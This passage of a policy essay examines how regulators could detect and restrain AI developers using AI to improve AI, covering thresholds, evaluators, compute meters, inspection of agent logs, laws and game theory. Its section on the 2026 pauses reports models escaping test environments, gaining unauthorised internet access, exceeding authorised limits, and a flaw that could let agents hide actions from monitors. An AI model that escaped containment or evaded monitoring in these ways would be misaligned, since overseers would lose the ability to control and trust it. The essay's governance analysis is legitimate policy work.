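OpenAI's experience with hacking shows how hard it can be to agree that a model has reached a threshold. After the Hugging Face breach, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if such an attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a newer model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical under certain conditions, and it might do the same with a self-improving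 model.

These rules may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic (2026) sets a lower speed threshold, which is AI that doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate would fit into one. In April the company clarified that this doesn't mean doubling researchers' productivity. Doubling progress would take a much larger productivity gain, because research also needs compute. If staff account for a third of research effort, they would have to become eight times as productive to double that effort.

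METR's findings, published in November, show how much such details matter. Extra chips and staff could explain part of the doubling in Anthropic's speed over a year, but The Straits Times seems to credit AI, describing the models as improving nearly twice as fast with its help. Neither description uses Anthropic's baseline of 2018 to 2024. A legal limit on speed would have to specify the starting year, the measure of capability and how to separate AI's contribution from other factors.

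Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed its threshold. Until February 2026, its policy required it to identify the most pressing misalignment risks and explain how it had reduced them if a model crossed an earlier threshold for AI research. Anthropic admitted that month that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold had become more subjective than it would like. Under the rewritten policy, it publishes Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of these reports and approves the reviewers. The policy allows Anthropic to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate but does not require it to.

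Google DeepMind also set two levels for AI research in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The first applies when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The second applies when AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google decides whether a model has reached either level, and has committed to reviewing its safety case before releasing such a model or using it internally on a large scale.

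A regulator couldn't simply copy any one of these thresholds into law. OpenAI's speed test requires a fivefold acceleration, Anthropic's requires a doubling, and Google's test of automation depends partly on the price of running AI. A developer could therefore cross one threshold long before the others.

### Measurements a rule could rest on

Chen and colleagues think the most neglected part of research on self-improvement is measurement good enough for governance. Companies publish many figures, but most would make poor legal limits.

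Research activity is easy to count. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began tracking this in January 2025. Regulators should want such figures, but a legal cap on the number of experiments would penalize researchers who carefully repeat their tests, and it wouldn't stop a company that needed only one brilliant experiment. Spending on agents has a similar weakness as a measure. A few researchers use many agents while most use them sparingly, so a company's average may describe hardly anyone.

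Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is more informative because it separates work that AI leads from work in which it only helps. But somebody has to judge which kind of work each task is. An auditor could independently rate a random sample of the same tasks and publish how often its ratings matched the original ones. That would be good enough for compulsory reporting but a weak basis for a ban, because a company could divide one AI-led project into many small tasks that people nominally direct.

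OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure of a model's intelligence. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI considers perplexity the closest thing to an IQ score for a model and would combine it with other tests.

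Perplexity is convenient because it is a single number that takes little compute to calculate. But it depends on the test text and on how the model splits that text into tokens, so a regulator would need to standardise both and keep the text secret. It also might not reflect abilities that a model gains from reinforcement learning or better tools. According to РБК-Україна, OpenAI itself thinks that a measure of intelligence doesn't guarantee control. At the first capability threshold, OpenAI would therefore require developers to show that they can monitor the model's behaviour well enough.

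None of these measurements is reliable enough to use alone, but a rule could use different ones for different purposes. Compute is easy to count, so the rule could use it to select which models to test. Those that score high enough on tests of research ability could then be subject to stricter rules. People would have to approve major changes to how these models are trained, and inspectors would plant faults to check whether those people notice them. Faster progress would lead to an investigation instead of an automatic ban, because new chips might be the cause.

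Checks should start before a developer uses a new model internally, since the model could spend months helping to build the next one before its public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* already treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. OpenAI keeps models in isolated environments during research. When staff use the models, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. Amodei similarly wants risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally. These stages would give regulators recognisable points at which to require approval.

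Under such a rule, the engineer could keep using code completion, the researcher could run overnight trials, and a customer could ask for a small model. The manager could approve a new training method only after showing that people understood it and had tested it independently.

For the training data, people could approve the grader and inspect a random sample of the solutions. If they checked 1,000 and found no serious flaws, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all the solutions were seriously flawed. A set of 10 million could still contain up to 30,000 seriously flawed solutions, so they would also need to test the finished successor.

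A hospital's model could keep learning about diseases, but its developer would need approval before using it for AI research. Any model that keeps learning would also need new tests at regular intervals, and sooner if many copies pooled what they had learned. Frequent tests would be expensive, but longer intervals would give the model more time to acquire abilities nobody had tested.

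## Whether developers could be stopped from using their own AI

A rule about self-improvement is useful only if somebody can tell when a developer breaks it. Developers can restrain their customers fairly well, because customers reach a frontier model through the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse a request, record it or close the account. No outside party has this control over a developer's use of its own model. The developer holds the trained parameters, the chips that run them and the records of what the model did, and it can change all three.

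There are five places to intervene: the model, the service people use it through, the computing power it needs, the organisation that runs it, and the law. Measures at the model and the service are the easiest to introduce, but they mostly restrain customers rather than developers.

### Refusals and terms of service

A developer can train a model to refuse requests for help with AI research, as it already does for weapons. It can also run a classifier, a program that reads each request and diverts those it recognises as AI research. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced restrictions of this kind with Claude Fable 5. The model's system card, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), describes interventions against "requests targeting frontier LLM development" (an LLM is a large language model). Its examples include building pretraining software and designing AI chips. According to *Thoughts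 on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, Anthropic was worried about speeding up AI development in general but was unsure how severe that risk was.

At first, customers couldn't see the restriction, and Fable still answered flagged requests, but less well. Willison reports that after an outcry Anthropic apologised and began visibly sending those requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Anthropic had estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). But even a narrow filter catches legitimate work. Futurism reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the restriction was already interfering with its programming for running models on graphics chips.

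Anthropic kept using Claude for its own research throughout. Refusals would bind a developer only if they were built into every version of the model, including those that only staff can use. An inspector could test whether a model declines several hundred research requests, but this would show only how that version responds to those requests, not whether the company has another version. The company could also train the model to comply. Refusals are therefore most useful when a company wants to keep a rule but worries that individual employees or customers will break it.

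Terms of service are even weaker. Anthropic's terms already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company can search its records for suspicious requests and close accounts, but it can't see what customers do with the answers. The terms also can't restrain Anthropic, because a company can't make a contract with itself.

Willison's blog includes an "easy solution" that reverses this arrangement. The developer with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everybody else could. This is meant to stop the frontier from advancing. But a rival could use the top model to build a better one, and the restriction would then pass to the rival. That might still slow progress, but outsiders would need a way to check that the leader was keeping its promise.

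### Licences, meters and limits on compute

Controls on compute can restrict the developer too. A government could license large computing clusters, require meters on their chips, or limit the share of a company's compute that goes to internal research. Large clusters are fairly hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity.

A meter can show how many chips were busy and for how long. It may also identify a large training run, in which thousands of chips exchange data for weeks. Reinforcement learning runs are harder to identify because the model spends much of the run producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

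Meters are worst at showing what AI agents are working on. An agent that writes a new chatbot feature and an agent that writes training software may both run the same model on the same chips, so somebody has to label the work. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic classified about 6% of the compute for its AI research and development as safety work, and about 12% of the compute for the AI-driven part of that research, Mint reports. A company can therefore sort its compute by purpose, but Anthropic assigned these labels itself, and it acknowledges that the industry has no standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

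A limit on the *share* of compute would also loosen as a developer's total compute grew. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for internal research. A 20% limit would reduce that to 20. If the developer's total then grew 2.5-fold in a year, 20% of the new total would be 50 units again. A limit on the absolute amount would last longer, although better algorithms would gradually weaken it too.

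If a developer rents chips from a cloud company, an inspector can check the developer's logs for omissions against the cloud company's bills. A developer that owns its data centres has no such bills, so the inspector would need sealed meters or electricity records instead.

### Evaluators inside the company

Somebody has to look inside the organisation to find out what the work is for. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with continuing access to its models and records. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares such evaluators to the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. Amodei promised in September to bring them into Anthropic, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

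Six days after Amodei's promise, a group of twelve research organisations published an open letter on how this should work, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. They set five conditions:

- **Independence.** Frontier developers must not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
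- **Variety.** Each developer should take in several evaluators with different expertise, who are free to say where they disagree.
- **Openness.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Companies may redact only to protect such things as security, privacy and trade secrets, and only through a time-limited process.
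- **Protection.** Evaluators need safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues even if their findings are unflattering.
- **Access.** Evaluators should see what senior employees doing comparable risk assessments see, and talk to staff one to one.

Access matters especially for self-improvement, because most of the evidence is in systems the public never uses. Anthropic comes closest to providing this access to outsiders. Since October, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

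But METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. The last exclusion is a serious gap. If Claude designed a better architecture for its successor, that could be its most important contribution to self-improvement, and METR couldn't examine it directly. Anthropic's other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in one risk report, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

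OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and their access is narrower. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.
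- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers study what happens inside models during training.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is doing this but says it falls well short of Altman's promise. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, and none can read the company's Slack messages. Anthropic relied partly on Slack messages to estimate how much of its research Claude leads, so an evaluator without them would struggle to make a similar estimate for OpenAI. The restriction on Transluce is also a problem for such an estimate, since a developer could use an unreleased model to build the next one.

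Evaluators also need enough time. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the investigators made these admissions themselves.

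According to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in early October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. One idea under discussion was for company employees to watch the evaluators work. This might prevent leaks, but an engineer is unlikely to tell evaluators about breaking a rule while a colleague is listening.

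Bak-Coleman doubts that the evaluators are independent enough. Many of their organisations depend on the same group of charitable funders, and people move between them and the AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he says that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's detailed standard, misses evaluators' recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

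That last objection is hard to answer while companies choose their own evaluators. A regulator could assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry, so that they wouldn't lose their next contract over a critical report. Evaluators might still hope for a job at the company. A two-year ban on taking one would help, though it would also make it harder to recruit people who understand frontier models.

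The science of testing AI is weak too. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the specific settings of a test. This is less of a problem for a rule about how companies use AI, because an evaluator can find out whether a company used a model to write training code without predicting how the model will behave in the world. That work is closer to an audit, and depends more on good records than on good tests.

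### Staff who report violations

Employees may know things that the records don't show, for example that a manager told a team to describe its research as maintenance. They will report such things only if they think it is safe. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, other employees will now be more hesitant to talk to evaluators.

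California law protects some AI whistleblowers, mainly those whose job is to deal with serious safety risks. It covers what they tell the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not what they tell private evaluators such as METR. A law that relied on embedded evaluators should also protect what whistleblowers tell those evaluators.

Whistleblowers also become less useful as AI does more of the work. A secret project with 200 engineers has 200 people who could report it. If five engineers can run the same project with several hundred AI agents, the company has to trust only five people.

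### Finding AI research among 30,000 agents

An inspector at a company like Anthropic would have to find out which AI agents were working on the next model and which were improving products for customers. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

The inspector cannot read everything. The agents made more than a billion decisions that month, or about 32 million a day. At one minute per decision, reading them all would take around 67,000 people working eight-hour days.

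The company's existing monitors wouldn't settle the matter either. They flag agents that do something dangerous or unauthorised, so they wouldn't flag one that carries out AI research exactly as its supervisor asked.

The inspector needs records that connect each agent's work to what the company later did with it:

| Record | What it could show | How the inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction, the person who gave it and the project | The stated purpose of the work | Interview that person privately |
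| The model version each agent ran | Whether the agent used a restricted model | Compare it with the list of training runs |
| The history of the code | Whether an agent's code went into training software or a product | Follow a random sample of changes |
| The computing jobs each agent started | Whether it trained or tested models, and on what scale | Compare the total with meters, electricity use or cloud bills |
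| The sources of training data | Whether a later model learned from an agent's output | Search the data for samples of that output |
| Approvals | Who allowed a result into a new model, and when | Ask the approver to explain the change |

With these records, the inspector could start with the newest model and trace which code, data and methods went into it, and which agents produced them. This is more reliable than asking each team for the purpose of its work, because a result used in the new model contributed to it however the team described the work. But the inspector would find violations only after the model exists.

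The inspector could also check current work by drawing a random sample. Suppose the company labels all 30,000 agents as product agents, and the inspector examines the tasks of 500 and finds no AI research. The inspector could then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of the labels are wrong, but almost 180 agents could still be doing AI research. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, agents that worked a total of 800 hours outperformed two researchers. A group of 180 agents could do that much work in about four and a half hours.

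A random sample could expose a company that had put a large part of its agents onto forbidden research, but it could easily miss a small, capable team. The inspector would do better to concentrate on agents with access to the training cluster. The company could make this much easier by running product agents on a separate system that can't start training jobs or change training code. The inspector could then spend most of the visit checking that the separation worked.

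The records also wouldn't be enough to classify work that helps both products and research, such as making the company's models run faster. The classification would depend on how the rule is worded.

Ideas are harder to trace than code. An engineer might read an agent's report, understand the suggestion and write the code without further help. The code history would show only the engineer's name. Interviews or staff surveys might reveal the agent's contribution. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR has already asked Anthropic to improve its surveys of how staff use models internally by including more participants and collecting more detailed answers.

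All of this assumes that the records are accurate and complete. A company could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited them later. Nobody could reconstruct the logs from the fingerprint, so the company's secrets would be protected. However, the fingerprint can't show that an entry was true when written, or that the company recorded everything. To check those things, the inspector would have to compare the logs with something outside the company's control, such as the electricity used.

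### Research on verification

Anthropic plans to eventually have its evaluators do some of this work by verifying its safety practices and monitoring figures such as the share of research that Claude leads, according to its post on measuring the pace of development. But in January 2026, a large group of researchers concluded that outsiders still had no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety and security claims were accurate (Brundage 2026). Brundage, who led the work, runs an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies.

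Agreements between countries are harder still, because a government may be helping its companies to conceal the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The methods are meant to be combined, so that a country would have to defeat all six to cheat without risking detection.

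Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but many of the devices needed had yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent. Their study covers only work that uses thousands of high-end chips, so their methods would suit an agreement about huge training runs much better than one about small experiments in which an AI agent tests a new algorithm.

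Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Just Showed Us AI Building Itself* reports that Anthropic admits training runs are far harder to verify than missile silos. Satellites can photograph both silos and data centres, because both are large and fixed in place, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its chips are calculating.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including some senior executives, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Their request suggests that the tools weren't ready. The tools would also need funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that even the existing evaluators lack a viable business model.

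The inspection needn't be very expensive for a developer that already spends billions on chips, though the developer would have to pay for keeping the logs and for the time staff spend explaining their work. The risk to trade secrets may be a bigger problem, which explains why the negotiations over publication have been so difficult.

### What present laws require of internal use

Present laws only partly cover developers' internal use of AI. The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to models that a company places on the EU market, and it exempts research and development before that point. Providers of the most powerful general models, which are presumed to include those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must assess and reduce serious risks, including risks from the models' development. The act therefore probably covers a model that a company sells in Europe and also uses for its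 own research. It is much less clear whether the act covers a model the company has never released, even though that model may be better at research.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the act was suited to handling the risks from unruly AI. Four hundred scientists from 34 countries had just called for more, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). They said voluntary commitments weren't enough and asked for a body that would set isolation standards for the whole industry and make serious incidents public. Their approach might prevent a repeat of the Hugging Face breach, but it wouldn't stop a company from improving its AI inside a perfectly isolated network.

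California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months. Legislators revised New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow California's law closely, so it should treat internal use similarly. But it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

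None of these laws forbids a company from using AI to do its AI research. California requires a developer to publish a plan and follow it, but the developer writes the plan itself. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, while California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a millionth of the value of a trillion-dollar company.

Legal liability could make companies more careful without telling them how to do research. If an AI causes damage, its victims can sue. But a fault might pass through several generations of models before it hurt anyone, and the victims would then have to show which decision had caused it. Liability also can't deter a company from risking a disaster it doesn't expect anybody to survive.

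The independent authority that AI Safety Connect and its partners want would make developers demonstrate that their most capable systems meet safety requirements. This would make an inspector's job much easier, because under an ordinary ban the inspector has to prove that the company did forbidden research. If the company had to show where every part of a new model came from before using it, the authority could withhold permission because of a gap in the records, without the inspector having to discover what had happened in the gap. But the authority would need enough skilled staff to answer promptly, or it would hold up harmless models too.

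### Open-weight models and small developers

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Everyone who downloads them has the same control over the model that a frontier developer has over its own. The original developer can't recall the copies or see how people use them. A licence can forbid AI research, but it is useful only against people the developer can identify and sue. Further training can also remove a model's refusals.

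Any check on an open-weight model's ability to do AI research has to come before its release. A regulator might require developers to keep the weights of the models that are best at AI research private. This would hurt universities and small companies, which depend on open-weight models, and safety researchers, who often need to examine or change a model's parameters.

Compute would still limit what people could do with such a model. Suppose one AI chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would then take 1,000 chips about nine and a half months. A hobbyist could not run that many chips for that long, but many companies and every large government could. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about a month two years later, so a regulator would have to watch smaller clusters each year.

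Training a small language model once took a trained engineer, but a small developer now needs little skill to do it. In an experiment by Conitzer, an ordinary AI service trained one from a single prompt, and he was surprised at how smoothly it went. A rule that depended on AI development being difficult would already be out of date for small models.

The trial doesn't show that an ordinary user can start recursive self-improvement. The new model was far less capable than the AI that built it, so it couldn't have taken over the work and built something better. Conitzer points out that he had no access to the best internal models. He also says the trial shows only that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps, not that it can come up with radically new ideas. A single informal trial is little evidence of how often an AI would succeed.

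Conitzer is only partly reassured that ordinary users have too little compute to train powerful models. He expects that more capable AI is doing similar work inside the companies, with fewer restrictions and far more resources. An AI might also find an algorithm good enough to let it train a model more powerful than itself. For now, it makes sense to concentrate inspections on large developers because of their greater resources. A law strict enough to stop Conitzer's experiment would also stop students from training small models for a class, and it would do almost nothing to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

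That could change if people could train powerful models on ordinary computers. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that police should then pursue underground AI researchers as determinedly as they would pursue people enriching uranium in a garage. But uranium is rare enough for governments to account for, while most homes have computers. To enforce a ban, a government would have to monitor what people run on their own machines, and an agent training a forbidden model might look much like one editing a film.

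## Whether companies, states and AI systems would hold back

A rule needs less policing if the people it binds want to follow it. Many people in the industry want to be able to slow down but don't want to do it alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' July letter with 1,386 signatures, says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by itself. In a comment published with the letter, Sutskever wrote that the power of future AI will require unprecedented measures like those in the letter. He added that they will work only if they are international, and that they could make things worse if done badly. Eight months earlier, he had only hoped for some kind of agreement.

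### Conitzer's game

At the FAR.AI event in October, some people compared recursive self-improvement to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. Others disagreed. Conitzer wrote down a simple game to find out when the comparison holds.

Two players, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start RSI. A player that starts gets a benefit of 1 but causes an expected harm of *r* to both players, measured on the same scale. (This *r* is not the return to research in the feedback loop.) Expected harm is the size of the damage multiplied by its probability, so an *r* of 3/4 could mean a 75% chance of losing as much as the benefit is worth, or a 1% chance of losing 75 times as much.

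Suppose the harms add up, so that two projects do twice as much damage as one. A player that starts gains 1 and adds *r* to its own losses, whatever the other does, so it is better off starting if *r* is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*. When *r* is above 1/2, that is worse than the 0 they would get if neither started. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, both players are better off if both start than if neither does. Above 1, a player that starts loses more than it gains, so it is better off not starting even if the other does.

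Conitzer also considers the opposite extreme, in which a second project adds no danger to the first. This would be the case if RSI either always ends humanity or never does, and nobody knows which.

| Expected harm of one project | Both start | Only one starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4, harms add up | −1/2 each | 1/4 for the player that starts, −3/4 for the other | 0 each |
| 3/2, harms add up | −2 each | −1/2 for the player that starts, −3/2 for the other | 0 each |
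| 3/2, harms don't add up | −1/2 each | −1/2 for the player that starts, −3/2 for the other | 0 each |

If the harm is 3/2 whether one player starts or both do, the best choice depends on the other player. If the other refrains, starting lowers a player's payoff from 0 to −1/2, so it makes sense to refrain too. If the other has already started, joining in raises the payoff from −3/2 to −1/2, so it makes sense to start too. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, because neither player can do better by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate.

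Conitzer thinks a different story fits better. Two people rent the two halves of a house that may be built of extremely flammable materials. Both like candles. If the materials are flammable and either tenant lights a candle, the house burns down with everything in it, though the tenants always escape. The risk is large enough that neither would light a candle if they lived there alone. But if the neighbour is already burning candles, giving them up won't save the house, so each tenant may as well enjoy some.

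Conitzer finds it crazy that two people would end up like this, and thinks it could only happen gradually. Perhaps the tenants had always lit tiny candles that gave off little heat, and when the shops had only very large ones, both carried on out of habit. AI companies are similarly used to pushing ahead with less ambitious systems, so each expects the others to push ahead with RSI. Conitzer thinks people should be able to coordinate on the safer course, because RSI changes the situation as much as the large candles do. He also worries that the story makes the danger sound better understood than it is.

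### What would keep both players to restraint

Conitzer's payoffs imply how large a penalty would deter cheating, though he doesn't calculate it. When *r* is 3/4 and the harms add up, a player that breaks mutual restraint gains 1/4. If an inspector has a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty has to exceed 1/2 for cheating to leave the player worse off on average. If the chance is 10%, the penalty has to exceed 2.5.

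Suppose recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be worth $100 billion to a company, and the chance of detection is 50%. The fine would have to be more than $50 billion to deter it. California's maximum penalty for breaking its AI law is $1 million per violation.

The penalty also has to deter the player that sees the least danger. A developer that puts *r* at 1/4 expects to gain 3/4 by cheating, so with the same chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 1.5, three times as much. Developers' estimates of the danger probably differ by more than that, and a regulator can't see what a company's managers believe.

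In the flammable house, neither tenant gains by lighting the first candle, so they don't need a penalty to hold back, only enough trust in each other. With a harm of 3/2, a player that starts gets −1/2 whatever the other does, while a player that refrains loses 3/2 if the other starts and nothing otherwise. Refraining is better only if the other's chance of starting is below one third. If the harm is 10, refraining is better as long as that chance is below 90%. So players that expect more harm from recursive self-improvement (RSI) need less trust in each other to hold back.

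Inspections would therefore have to catch cheats in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mainly reassure honest players in the flammable house. If the harms add up only partly, with a second project adding half as much harm as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1 and a flammable house when *r* is between 1 and 2. Neither player should start if *r* is above 2. Conitzer thought most people at the event would have put *r* well above 3/2.

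### What the game leaves out

There are more than two frontier developers, and a level of risk that seems acceptable for one or two projects can be unacceptable for an industry. If five developers start and the harms add up, each gets 1 − 5*r*, so all five would prefer mutual restraint once *r* is above 1/5. At an *r* of 1/4, two developers would each gain 1/2 by going ahead together, but five would each lose 1/4.

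The game also includes only the harm *r* that each player suffers, so a company could sensibly start a project even if the damage to the rest of the world far exceeded the company's gain.

Conitzer assumes that, apart from the harm, a rival's success doesn't affect a player. He says that changing this assumption wouldn't affect his argument. That is true of each player's choice to start, but the change would affect how much players gain from an agreement. Suppose a rival's success costs a company 1/2 in lost customers. Both companies would then prefer mutual restraint whenever *r* is above 1/4, rather than only when it is above 1/2. But a company would be more tempted to cheat if it could avoid that loss by starting first.

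Real companies also make many decisions one after another. If one saw its rival take a small step towards RSI, it could do the same, and the fear of this might hold both back. That depends on each noticing the other's steps in time, which would be hard if the feedback loop became very fast.

Finally, nobody has a button that starts RSI. Conitzer admits that the button is a convenient abstraction and that some RSI projects would fail. But he points out that people could turn a gradual process into a clear decision by defining a red line. Without one, a company might not know that it had broken its promise.

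### The pauses of 2026

AI companies did hold back several times in 2026. They paused for days or weeks, and never stopped all AI research.

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August, after an unreleased model had escaped its test environment, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the two-week pause covered reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August and began releasing Astra within a week of restarting it.

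Anthropic described a narrower pause at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It stopped external tests of its models' hacking ability, and for several weeks it stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Other training could continue.

OpenAI's September pause was much broader. One of its research models had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped both the reinforcement learning of its frontier models and its own internal use of them, and resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Of all the pauses, it came closest to what a ban on self-improvement would require, because OpenAI stopped using its best models internally. But OpenAI still had its less capable models, and it never promised to keep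 AI out of AI research.

OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and then decided for itself that it was safe to resume training. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched those that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs when they published their findings three weeks after training resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

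OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits, as Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains. The decision was costly because OpenAI makes its money by selling access to its models, but the company could still use the model for its own research.

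These decisions all make sense for a selfish company. An AI that hacks strangers can bring lawsuits and drive away customers, so the company that built it bears a good part of the harm. In the game's terms, *r* was probably above 1 for the particular thing each company stopped doing. A harder test is whether a company would give up something that would benefit it and endanger mainly other people.

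Anthropic's latest delay comes closer to that test. On 30 November Amodei announced the company would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, which Amodei admits will make up for some of the lost time. He said the delay will last longer if he isn't satisfied with the company's security by January.

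Anthropic made this announcement 11 days after a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion, so it could easily afford to wait, but it now has public shareholders who may be less patient. Six weeks is about 12% of a year, and OpenAI's 11 days were about 3%. If Amodei is right that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, a six-week standstill would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, so a company could do this once or twice but hardly every few months.

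The pauses also didn't spread. Google kept releasing new models through the autumn. OpenAI complained that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. It responded by publishing figures on its models' perplexity over time, although it considers such figures commercially sensitive. They would show rivals how capable OpenAI's models had become, but not whether AI had built those models.

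According to UA.News, Amodei has concluded that only a law can make everybody comply. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in September, Martin also doubted that the industry's competing incentives would allow a slowdown. So far he has been mostly right. The pauses are evidence that companies will make some sacrifices for safety, but each company chose its own terms and could end its pause whenever it liked.

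### The White House accord and the talks with China

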